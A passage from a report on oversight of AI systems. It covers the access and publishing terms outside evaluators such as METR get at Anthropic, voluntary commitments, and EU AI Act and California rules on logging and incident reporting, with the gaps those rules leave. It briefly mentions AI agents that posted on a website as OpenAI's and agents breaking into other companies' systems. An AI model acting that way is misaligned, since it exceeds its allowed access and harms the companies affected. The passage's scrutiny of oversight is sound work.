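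The report describes falsified transcripts and missing data, so the restrictions don't seem to have made it flattering. The limits on scope did more damage than the redactions, because they kept some questions from being asked at all. According to Blumenthal's letter, after the report appeared, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Whether there was a broader pattern turned out to be one of the most important questions, and the terms had excluded it.

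### Later terms at Anthropic

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

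Anthropic is planning three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the highest level, with access like an employee's and publishing rights similar to those at the middle level.

Even METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding customer data protects customers, but it could prevent METR from studying failures that happened while customers were using an agent. The architecture matters because it can affect what there is for investigators to read. Blumenthal's letter cites safety researchers' warnings that technical changes in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could make a similar investigation harder in future.

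METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that a reviewer can disagree in public even when the company has wide powers to redact. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

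Some evaluators are less independent. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for similar work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators inside a lab should have no other significant business with it.

### What the law requires

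These arrangements are largely voluntary. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to publish as much detail about the attack as it did. Developers have pledged, in an accord signed at the White House, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. The provider must also give authorities access to its logs on reasoned request. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these rules would not apply to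 it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. It gave the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards are ready. Two other provisions could narrow the logging duties:

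- Systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
- For AI in certain regulated products, the European Commission can limit requirements, including those on logging, where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The postponement doesn't cover that article, but it does cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty has little practical effect yet. Reporting duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models already apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office can now investigate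 some systems built on such models, demand information and carry out inspections. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Senator Blumenthal is promoting a federal bill that would require independent audits.

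### What the duties leave out

Article 12 describes the purposes of a log, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain. A provider could plausibly comply without storing the model's answers, which an engineer would need to replay a run. The article also doesn't mention the permissions in force at each action, the text that compaction removed or who approved a payment. It doesn't require an outside witness, so the provider could be the only party that holds the log. The technical standards may fill some of these gaps when they are published.

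The provisions also limit who receives the records. Providers report incidents and show logs to authorities, and the amended Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through those authorities. The provisions give a company whose systems an agent has broken into no comparable right to the agent's log.

Legislators can be more specific about what logs must contain. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the log to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A similar list for agents that spend money would add only a few lines.
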